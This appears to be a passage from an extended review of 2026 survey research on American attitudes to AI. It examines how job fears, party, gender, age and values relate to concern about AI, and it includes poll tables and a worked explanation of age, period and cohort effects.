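| March 2026 | White-collar | Blue-collar | Household income under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned AI may make own job obsolete | 32% | 22% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 21% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 71% | 73% | 72% | 76% | 71% | 63% |
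| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 50% | 59% | 60% | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| Use AI for their job | 49% | 18% | 11% | 27% | 41% | 62% |

The poll included 800 employed adults. If half were white-collar and half blue-collar, the margin of error on a gap between the groups would be about 8.6 points, which the 10-point gap in job fears only just exceeds. That gap is entirely in the share who were "somewhat" concerned, since 9% of each group were very concerned. The two groups agreed about jobs in general, and blue-collar workers were, if anything, more negative about AI's effect on daily life.

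The income data fit the idea that people welcome AI when they gain from it. Households earning over $200,000 were the only income bracket in which more people expected AI to do good (52%) than harm, and workers in those households were the most likely to use AI on the job.

Differences in worry by income match measured automation risk less well. Workers in the poorest households seldom use AI at work, yet they worried about their jobs as much as workers in middle-income households. In a May YouGov poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) reports that a European Commission survey of 18 countries also found fear of losing work to AI highest among younger,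 lower-income and less-educated people.

These results may be compatible, since office workers may be more likely to lose tasks to AI, while poorer workers would find it harder to recover from losing a job. Jacobs provides tentative evidence that the ability to recover matters. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for status were among those who saw the greatest threat to their own work, but they were the most confident of finding another good job and the least negative about AI's effect on politics. Still, an explanation that predicts worry among office workers because of their tasks, and among poorer workers because of their finances, could fit almost any pattern. To test it properly, a survey would need to measure savings, job prospects and automation risk in the same people.

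People without jobs appear to have been nearly as pessimistic about AI's effect on employment as people with jobs. Quinnipiac did not publish their answers separately, but 70% of all adults expected fewer jobs, and the figures for employed people, who made up 63% of adults, were 71% to 73%. This implies that roughly two-thirds of people without jobs also expected AI to reduce employment. Some of them were presumably looking for work or had working relatives, but many were retired, so people can be pessimistic about the job market without having a job to lose.

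### Differences between kinds of work

Broad categories such as "white-collar" hide differences in the work people do. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people in the United States between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked respondents to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to AI within two years. The average answer was 21% in occupations with high automation risk and 16% in those with low risk, a difference that leaves most of the variation in fear unexplained. Several older studies had found little or no relationship between measured risk and workers' own sense of it, so the link may have become stronger now that workers can try the technology.

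Users with above-median fear were also more likely to use AI for programming, technology design and mathematics, while those with below-median fear were more likely to use it for writing and critical thinking. Nearly half of the less fearful group used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful group. Hartley and colleagues suggest that programmers watch AI do the core of their job, whereas people who use it to draft emails experience it as help. This explanation would also fit the Chinese painters who became more worried about their market as they experimented with image generators. However, the survey did not distinguish a journalist's writing from an engineer's emails, so it cannot show whether professional writers are as worried as programmers.

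In a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that 73% of supervisors were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with 60% of other staff. Supervisors may expect to benefit from their teams' extra output without facing the same threat themselves. But 75% of AI users were optimistic, compared with under 40% of non-users, so supervisors could be more optimistic simply because they use AI more.

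### Fear for oneself and fear for society

In the March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own. Other surveys have found a similar gap for years. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. In Pew data that the Phoenix Center cites, about three in four workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, and a third expected a major impact on their own work.

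Workers can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and expect to keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs while nine workers in ten correctly expected to keep theirs. The Phoenix Center argues that no one can say workers are fooling themselves without knowing their true risk, which nobody has observed yet.

Asking for a probability makes personal fear look larger. Workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues gave an average chance of 20% of losing their job to AI within two years, though about half of those who did not use AI at work put it below 5%. A minority with very high estimates therefore raises the average considerably. The average is also hard to reconcile with a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which workers gave an average chance of 13% of losing their job for any reason within a year, which comes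 to about 24% over two years. For both averages to hold, AI would have to account for most of that risk. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in occupations with high automation risk, so these fears seem to reflect what workers expect rather than losses that have already happened.

People who fear for their own jobs tend to take a darker view of AI in general, at least when the question is about worry. In YouGov's May poll, 74% of those who were very worried about jobs their family relied on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who were not worried at all. This roughly fits the interests explanation, though people who are gloomy in general would also answer both questions negatively.

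The relationship can reverse when researchers ask workers how *likely* AI is to replace their jobs. Jacobs found that workers who thought replacement more likely had a less negative view of AI's effect on their country's politics. The pattern held in seven of nine major occupation groups and remained after he controlled for age, gender, education, part-time work and country.

This reversal is a problem for the simplest version of the interests explanation. A plausible reason for it is that many workers don't seem to regard replacement as a loss. Among those who expected AI to replace their own job, about half of the people who valued work mainly for its purpose, company or status expected AI to be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with only 23% of those who worked mainly for pay and benefits. By contrast, Jacobs found that people who expected AI to *harm* jobs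 in their industry were much more negative about its political effects.

Expected harm therefore predicts attitudes better than expected automation does. But someone's view of what AI will do to their industry may come from a general like or dislike of the technology. Measured automation risk avoids this circularity but is a weaker predictor.

### Telling workers about the threat

Experiments that warn people about a threat to jobs have often failed to support the interests explanation. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, in which making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. According to Haslberger and colleagues, Zhang's participants did change their factual beliefs about the risk, whether the information was general or about their own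 job. They seem to have believed the information without concluding that the government should change what it does.

Warnings about advanced AI had a similar result. In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts together modestly increased concern about unemployment due to technology but left policy preferences essentially unchanged. When each forecast was tested separately, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people found the distant date more credible, but with three forecasts tested, the result could also be due to chance.

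At least one experiment has found stronger effects. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) reprints a column on a study in which fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation.

One reason for the disagreement may be that averages conceal opposite reactions. When Arntz and colleagues gave people scientific information about the likely effects of automation, it reduced their concerns but shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs. It may also be that many people cannot tell what the news means for them. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about technology's effects on either routine or white-collar work,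 expecting it to increase support for regulation, especially among people whose kind of job it described. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, as predicted. Interests may influence opinion mainly among people who know enough to recognise them.

Making the threat concrete may have the same effect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxes on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In an earlier experiment described by Haslberger and colleagues, information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change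 but not for compensating workers. People who feel threatened may want to keep their jobs more than they want to be paid for losing them. If so, studies that ask only about benefits and retraining will miss part of the effect. But Menon and Zhang did ask about limits on automation and still found no meaningful change.

Messages about the whole economy can also change whether people want politicians to intervene. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues showed some of their 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy a fictitious political statement saying that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Among participants who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Because the statements were about society rather than the reader's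 own job, the shift could reflect concern for other people as easily as self-interest.

People also consider what regulation might cost. For *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed people in six countries in 2024, testing arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulation and alternatives to government. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs lowered support for regulation the most.

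### From job fears to fear of catastrophe

People in different occupations have little self-interested reason to disagree about extinction, which would be as bad for a plumber as for a payroll clerk. Attitudes could still differ if people who profit from AI prefer not to dwell on its dangers. The limited evidence suggests that fear for one's job and fear for humanity are largely separate.

In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, all of whom had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT for three work-like tasks: improving an email about a dispute, judging two persuasive texts and answering questions about a complex passage. The rest did the tasks unaided. Those who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs to technology. They were also less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity and less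 supportive of government limits on its use. Yet they favoured more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left politically.

The risk-insurance framework cannot easily explain that combination, because people wanted more protection without feeling more at risk. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but became concerned about others who might not. The experiment took place when few workplaces had adopted AI, and using a chatbot for half an hour is very different from watching colleagues lose their jobs. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* acknowledges that perceived personal risk may rise as companies use AI more widely.

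*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. This result doesn't show that people think extinction is unlikely, but it also gives no evidence that some groups see job loss as a first step towards it. The YouGov result on people who had worked in the technology industry is also consistent with a weak link between occupation and fear of catastrophe.

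Occupation is also a weak predictor of whether people want AI regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulation rose with income and education but had no significant association with occupation. As the interests explanation would predict, people who expected AI to affect them personally gave safety more priority over innovation. But so did people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, and "affected" could mean many things besides losing a job. The clearest sign that standing to gain from AI influences attitudes comes from respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. They still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else.

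### Whether the gains offset the threat

Workers who get the most out of AI do not seem to feel safer in their jobs. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, people who used AI at work put the chance of losing their job to it at 25% on average, compared with 18% for other workers. Among users in the same broad occupation and demographic group, estimates were 3.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten hours of use per week. People may learn from experience how much of their job AI can do, or workers who already feel threatened may use it more to keep up, a possibility this kind of survey cannot rule out.

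The gains do seem to improve people's overall view of AI. White-collar workers in the March poll were more likely than blue-collar workers to fear for their jobs, but also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives (43% against 32%). Heavy users in the Annenberg surveys likewise had a milder view of AI overall but were no less worried about jobs. In Jacobs' Indian sample, people who used AI at work saw a greater threat to their own job and a smaller threat to society.

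Workers can also want AI to take over part of their job while fearing what it will do to the rest. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that American workers were positive about automating certain tasks, particularly when it would free up time for more valuable work. But 28% expressed fears, concerns or other negative feelings when asked how they envisioned using AI in their daily work.

For some workers, higher productivity or even full compensation would not make up for losing their job. Jacobs asked people what share of their salary, as a guaranteed income, would persuade them to quit. About three-quarters said they would quit for their full salary or less, but 20% refused even 120% of it. Refusals were more common among those who valued their work for its own sake (23%) than among those who worked mainly for pay and benefits (14%).

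## The values explanation: trust, party, religion and gender

The workers who would turn down an offer of more than their full salary to give up their jobs were judging AI by something other than income. According to the values explanation, people more generally judge AI by whom they trust and what they think technology is for, so two people with the same facts and the same amount to lose can differ in how much they worry.

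American workers' views of their own jobs fit this well. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which about 14% of Democratic workers and 13% of Republican workers thought technology or AI was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be chance. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about worry in early 2026, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Excluding people who weren't working, the shares were about 48% and 30%. Democrats seem to have worried more than Republicans even though the two groups thought job loss about equally likely. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys took place at different times and the Annenberg question included losing some hours, which is a milder harm than losing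 a job.

### Cultural cognition and trust

This way of thinking about risk goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that people notice the dangers that fit their view of how society should be organised. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues later turned the theory into survey questions. They used the term "cultural cognition" for the tendency to read evidence about risk in line with the values of one's own group. Kahan reasons that people have more to lose by disagreeing with friends and allies than by being wrong about a distant risk, which has almost no effect on them as individuals.

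*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) describes two of the values that this research measures. Individualists think people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups defined by race, gender, wealth and political power. An individualist who hears that AI may eliminate jobs might suspect that the warning is an excuse for government control, while an egalitarian might see companies pushing their costs onto workers.

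Trust matters because most people cannot check for themselves whether an AI system is safe. The psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that trust in those who manage a technology was closely tied to how risky people thought it was, mainly when they knew little about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

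It is harder to show that distrust causes fear. In the 2023 German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed, 60% of people who thought the EU's planned AI rules were not strict enough strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 29% of those who thought the rules appropriate. Doubt about the rules may cause this fear or result from it. In the study's network, the influence runs from fear to doubt.

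### Party and ideology

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called AI risks very serious in a September poll. These percentages are for AI risks in general and exclude people who chose a milder answer. In Annenberg's summer survey, the gap ranged from 5 to 21 points depending on the harm.

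| Expect a negative effect on (June–July 2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| The U.S. overall | 41% | 36% | 5 |

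With samples of this size, a gap above about 7.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The widest gap is on the environment, which divided the parties long before chatbots existed. Cultural cognition predicts this, since people would fit a new technology into arguments they already have. Democrats were not clearly more negative about AI's overall effect, as they should have been if they simply disliked AI more.

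Earlier studies of ideology have conflicting findings, perhaps for the same reason. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues cite surveys in which liberals were more likely to expect AI to deepen inequality and reduce employment. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, summarise research in which conservatives were more apprehensive about AI. Both findings could be right if liberals and conservatives each worry most about the harms they already care about.

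### Why the party gap reversed

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI, but that the parties were level by June 2025. A year later, Democrats were the more concerned party, according to figures that Roser cites.

| Pew surveys | Republicans | Democrats |
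|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| More concerned than excited, 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| More concerned than excited, 2026 | 49% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2026 | 61% | 74% |

Over the same period, the Pew Research Center found almost no change among all adults, with 50% to 52% more concerned than excited every year, but concern fell ten points among Republicans and rose ten points among Democrats. Other polls also suggest that the Democratic lead is new. Tech Brew (2025) listed three more surveys that showed similar agreement between the parties, and RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) reported in February that an Ipsos survey had still found the parties' views largely the same.

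Lasting values should not change direction in three years, so the party gap cannot measure them directly. People's values may have stayed the same while the political meaning of AI changed. Axios (2026) described a yearly poll of company reputations in which OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The pollster John Gerzema said that big technology companies had looked left-leaning for a decade and that AI companies, except Anthropic, had since shifted to the right. A Republican who distrusts companies that seem to side with Democrats could therefore become calmer about AI without changing their values.

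People may also be following party leaders. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. Anthropic's reputation fits this idea. The company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and its scores in the two parties differ by only 1 point. If Republicans had warmed to AI companies regardless of politics, Anthropic should have a partisan gap like OpenAI's.

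Trump's voters also differ among themselves in the expected direction. *Poll* (2026) reports on a May survey of people who voted for him in 2024. Of those who identified with his MAGA movement, 42% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 51% of the others. The two groups may also differ in age, education and other ways, so loyalty to Trump isn't the only possible explanation.

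People can follow their leaders on AI only if they know where those leaders stand, and in early 2026 many voters saw neither party as better on AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from around the start of March in which 33% of voters thought both parties inadequate on the issue and another 24% saw little difference between them. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, and 13% of Republicans chose the Democrats. In Pew's February survey, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm society. That gap of only 6 points may be because cues from leaders were probably weak then.

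Trust in government changed along with the party in power, which can be explained without a theory of values because people in 2024 and 2026 were rating different administrations. Democrats had not given up on regulation in general. In March 2025, Anderson and Bishop report, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, the figures were about 33% and 54%. The change in trust in companies is more revealing, because the leading companies were largely the same in both years. Gottfried and colleagues found no meaningful party difference in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly.

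Growing worry among young adults, who lean Democratic, explains some of the change. Concern among under-30s, who make up about a fifth of adults, rose 13 points between 2023 and 2026. Even if that entire rise were among Democrats, who are roughly half of adults, it would add only about 5 points to the Democratic figure, half the actual increase. Some people will also have changed party. Pew compares whoever identified with each party at the time, so its figures cannot show how many individuals changed their minds about AI.

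Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Party loyalty did not prevent the rise among Republicans, and local costs seem to have mattered more than any reassurance from the White House.

The most likely explanation for this evidence is that AI's political associations changed, partly because of party leaders. If so, the partisan gap could reverse again under a different government.

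### Gender and religion

The gender gap looks more like a lasting difference, because Gottfried and colleagues found women more negative than men across Pew's surveys. In February 2026, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive one. When asked about AI's effect on them personally, 33% of women expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one, while men were almost evenly split (27% and 29%). Women were also more likely than men to say AI is advancing too quickly (68% compared with 58%).

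Use of AI explains little of the 7-point gender gap in views of AI's effect on society. Men led women by 11 points in chatbot use in 2024. That lead had disappeared by 2026, though 27% of men used chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women. Even if daily use shifted views by 25 points, the full gap between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users, the 7-point difference in daily use would account for less than 2 points of the gender gap.

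The gender gap also doesn't seem to depend on a lack of knowledge or a threatened job. Pew has found similar differences among AI experts, who know the technology well, and among teenagers, most of whom have no career to lose. In research on other technologies, men have also tended to see less danger than women. A general difference in outlook is therefore plausible, but it's unclear from these findings whether it lies in values, willingness to take risks, or what men and women expect technology to do to them.

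Religion is the least tested part of the values explanation. Neither Pew's February report nor Annenberg's tables split answers by religion, and the models of Cremaschi and colleagues and of Rafe and colleagues leave it out. Religion could plausibly raise or lower concern about AI. Someone who believes that humans have a special place in creation may object to machines that imitate them, while someone who trusts in divine providence may doubt that a machine could end humanity. Because religious Americans lean Republican, some of religion's effect may also appear as an effect of party in models that omit religion.

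### Comparing values and demographics in one model

Comparing answers by one trait at a time cannot separate differences by party from differences by education or gender. Three studies instead included many traits in one model, though each measured something different.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the role of values most directly, in a 2021 online survey of 3,524 American adults. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and techno-skepticism, which includes discomfort with new technology and cynicism about its developers. They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates many links between traits and attitudes at once, and found that all four were important predictors of attitudes to AI. People who expected AI to benefit themselves or society were more supportive of using it, but expected benefit did not drive their views on governing it. This is evidence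 that attitudes to regulation do not only reflect people's interests.

The model assumes that values influence attitudes to AI, not the reverse. That was reasonable in 2021, when few people had thought much about AI. A more serious problem is that techno-skepticism is close to being the same attitude it is supposed to explain. Individualism and egalitarianism don't have this problem, so their role is better evidence for the values explanation. The survey asked about AI in general and six uses, including policing, medical diagnosis and weapons, but not about extinction.

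Rafe and colleagues used latent class analysis to group 5,255 American adults whom Pew surveyed in August 2024 by the similarity of their answers to nine questions. The questions covered harms such as job loss, impersonation and misuse of personal data, as well as trust in AI and its regulation. They identified four groups: "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%), "Extreme Alarm" (29%), "Moderate Skeptics" (18%) and "AI Ambivalent" (11%).

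Demographics and politics poorly predicted which group a person belonged to. The model's pseudo-R² was 0.025, where 0 would mean that the predictors added nothing. This statistic is usually lower than the ordinary share of variance explained, but 0.025 is still small. Gender had one of the clearest effects. Men's odds of being in the least worried group rather than the Concerned Pragmatists were about twice women's.

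Republican affiliation and conservatism had opposite associations with extreme alarm. At the same ideology, a Republican's odds of being in the Extreme Alarm group rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists were 1.20 times a Democrat's. Each step towards conservatism on a five-point scale multiplied the odds by 0.90. A Republican two steps more conservative than a Democrat therefore had almost the same odds as the Democrat (1.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.97 times). This fits the near-equal party figures that Pew found a year later.

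The people most alarmed about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory, but they did not measure anyone's worldview. The theory's distinctive prediction is that different groups fear different things. People who worry about everything could be anxious, or could tend to choose the strongest answer on any scale. The number of groups is also partly a judgement, because adding more kept improving the statistical fit. The method can describe common combinations of worries but can't show that values produced them.

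The German network study is the only one of the three that included a direct question about loss of control. Cremaschi and colleagues estimated that voting intention accounted for 13.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements on AI and 0.0% of the variation in fear that AI would become uncontrollable. The 13.4% appears to be a share of the variation in the model's predictions. Support was 94% among left-leaning voters, 88% among right-leaning voters and 84% among everyone else, so voting intention explains only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

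General optimism about AI was a much better predictor of this fear. Among people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64% strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. But this belief is itself an opinion about AI, and could be an effect of the fear as easily as a cause. The survey had no questions about individualism, egalitarianism or general trust in institutions, so it shows only that left-right politics was a poor predictor of fear of uncontrollable AI in Germany in 2023, not that values in general were.

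### Whether values stand in for interests or exposure

Party and worldview could still be proxies for people's jobs, incomes and contact with AI, as party seems to be for the use of AI at work. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI at least a few times a week. Adjusting for education alone reduced the gap to 0.8 points, because 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. Adjusting also for other demographics, occupation and industry reversed the gap, leaving Democrats 2.1 points less likely to be frequent users.

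Party differences in concern do not fit the exposure explanation. Democrats use AI more, and heavy users have a less negative view of its overall effect, so on exposure alone Democrats should be less concerned than Republicans. Usage and party also divide people over different harms. Heavy users and non-users hardly disagreed about jobs, whereas Democrats and Republicans differed by 16 points on jobs and only 5 on the overall effect.

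Interests do no better at explaining the reversal. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats work in occupations where language models could speed up slightly more of the tasks. On Eloundou and colleagues' scale, Democrats' occupations scored 0.46 on average in late 2025 and Republicans' 0.43, but the difference was almost as large in 2024, so it barely changed while the gap in concern was reversing. Gender accounts for a little of the current gap. Men made up 60% of the Republican workers in the Gallup data and 46% of the Democratic ones, enough to produce about 1 point of the 6-point party gap in Pew's February survey.

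News is harder to rule out. In that Pew survey, 53% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had heard a lot about AI, but hearing more did not shift opinion in one direction. What people heard, and from whom, may matter more. Each party's supporters could have learned AI's new political associations from partisan news, but people also choose their news partly to suit their values. Separating the effects of news and values would require following the same people over time and recording which sources they use, or randomly assigning people to hear where party leaders stand on AI.

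## Age and cohort: why young American adults became more worried

When the Pew Research Center first asked Americans in 2021 whether AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, adults under 30 were the least concerned age group. By 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited, and that share had risen more than in any other age group.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
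|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023. After that, it rose another 13 points among under-30s, barely changed among people aged 65 and over, and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned also fell, from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

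Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar rise with a different question. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, it was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, so young adults went from 10 points below the national figure to 8 points above it.

### Where age makes a difference

Whether young adults are the most worried group depends on the question. On Pew's question about mood, they have only caught up with older people. They stand out more on Pew's February forecast question, where 48% of under-30s expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over, although older people were also more often unsure.

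Uncertainty affects the age comparison even more when people are asked about their own lives. Gottfried and colleagues found that 37% of under-30s and 28% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to affect them personally for the worse. But 29% of the older group were unsure, compared with 12% of the younger group. Excluding the unsure, the negative shares are about 42% and 39%, and the positive shares are almost identical. So among people with an opinion, the young and the old expect much the same for themselves and differ mainly in what they expect for society.

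The generations report similar levels of concern about AI when pollsters don't ask them to weigh it against excitement. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how concerned they were about AI.

| Generation | Born | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 1997–2008 | 78% | 35% |
| Millennials | 1981–1996 | 81% | 41% |
| Gen X | 1965–1980 | 79% | 36% |
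| Baby boomers | 1946–1964 | 82% | 34% |
| Silent Generation | 1928–1945 | 72% | 20% |

About four in five people in each of the four younger generations are concerned, so this question can reveal little about how those generations differ. It also can't distinguish someone with a few reservations about a useful tool from someone who wants nothing to do with it, since both could answer "somewhat concerned".

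In some polls, the young even appear to be the least worried. In May, YouGov found that 33% of under-30s were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, the highest share of any age group. It also found that 45% of under-30s thought AI was at least somewhat likely to create economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. In the AI Policy Institute poll of likely voters in June, 41% of those aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey that month, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was only 4 points.

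Both polls in which young people were relatively relaxed used non-random online samples. Opt-in polls have a poor record with young adults, so Pew's and Quinnipiac's probability samples deserve more weight. But recruitment may not fully explain the difference. The AI Policy Institute's youngest group runs to age 34 and includes only likely voters, who may differ from other young people.

### Fear of extinction by age

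Fear that AI will end humanity has grown among Americans as a whole. YouGov (2025) found that the share who were at least somewhat concerned about it rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters a year later, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026).

Those figures cover all ages, and few recent questions about extinction have results by age. The clearest age comparison is from 2023, when YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction. But general concern about AI was higher among older people in Pew's survey that year, with 61% of the oldest group more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of young adults. YouGov had already found that older people were less concerned about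 human extinction from any cause. YouGov's 2023 result may therefore reflect age differences in how people think about the end of the world more than in how they think about AI.

The closest 2026 question with an age split is the AI Policy Institute's statement about a serious risk of losing control of AI. Among likely voters, 77% of those aged 18 to 34 agreed, compared with 89% of those 65 and over. Older people were also more worried on the same poll's question about general concern, but the gap there was 32 points rather than 12. Excluding unsure respondents removes about half of the 12-point gap, since 15% of the younger group and 7% of the older group had no opinion.

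This doesn't show that older people have become more afraid of extinction than the young. The statement also calls for action by Congress, losing control wouldn't necessarily mean extinction, and the same poll probably understates general concern among the young. The 2023 comparison is still reason enough not to infer fear of extinction from general concern, because a group can rank high on general concern and low on fear of extinction, or the reverse.

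### Age, cohort and period effects

Three kinds of effect could explain Pew's figures. An age effect is a difference due to stage of life, which people grow into and out of. A cohort effect is a difference due to when people were born, which stays with them as they age. A period effect is a change that events cause in people of all ages at about the same time. Researchers cannot separate the three by arithmetic alone, because a person's age always equals the current year minus the year of birth.

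Suppose that each extra year of age adds *a* points to concern, each calendar year adds *p* and each later year of birth adds *c*. Surveys allow three comparisons:

- Of two people in the same survey, one who is a year older was also born a year earlier, so the difference between them is *a* − *c*.
- People who are 25 this year were born a year later than people who were 25 last year, so the difference is *p* + *c*.
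- The same people a year later are a year older in a new calendar year, so their answers change by *a* + *p*.

The change in the same people is the sum of the other two differences, since (*a* − *c*) + (*p* + *c*) = *a* + *p*. Surveys therefore give only two independent facts about three unknowns, so many combinations of the unknowns fit equally well. In an example with numbers close to Pew's, concern among all adults rose by an average of 3 points a year from 2021 to 2026, and in 2021 it was about a quarter of a point higher for each extra year of age.

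| Possible explanation | *a* | *p* | *c* | Older by a year, same survey | Same age, a year later | Same people, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events only, plus slight ageing | 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| A mixture | 1.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| No effect of events | 3.25 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 |

The last row seems far-fetched because it implies that people's concern rises by more than 30 points with each decade of life. But the survey figures fit it perfectly well, so we can reject it only by relying on what else we know about people.

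The problem applies to steady trends, but sudden changes are easier to interpret. Concern jumped in all four age groups between 2022 and 2023, when everyone had aged by only one year and few people had entered or left each group. Only a period effect could plausibly change so many people's views so quickly. Similarly, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new local data centres rose by 8 to 16 points in every age group over about four months in 2026.

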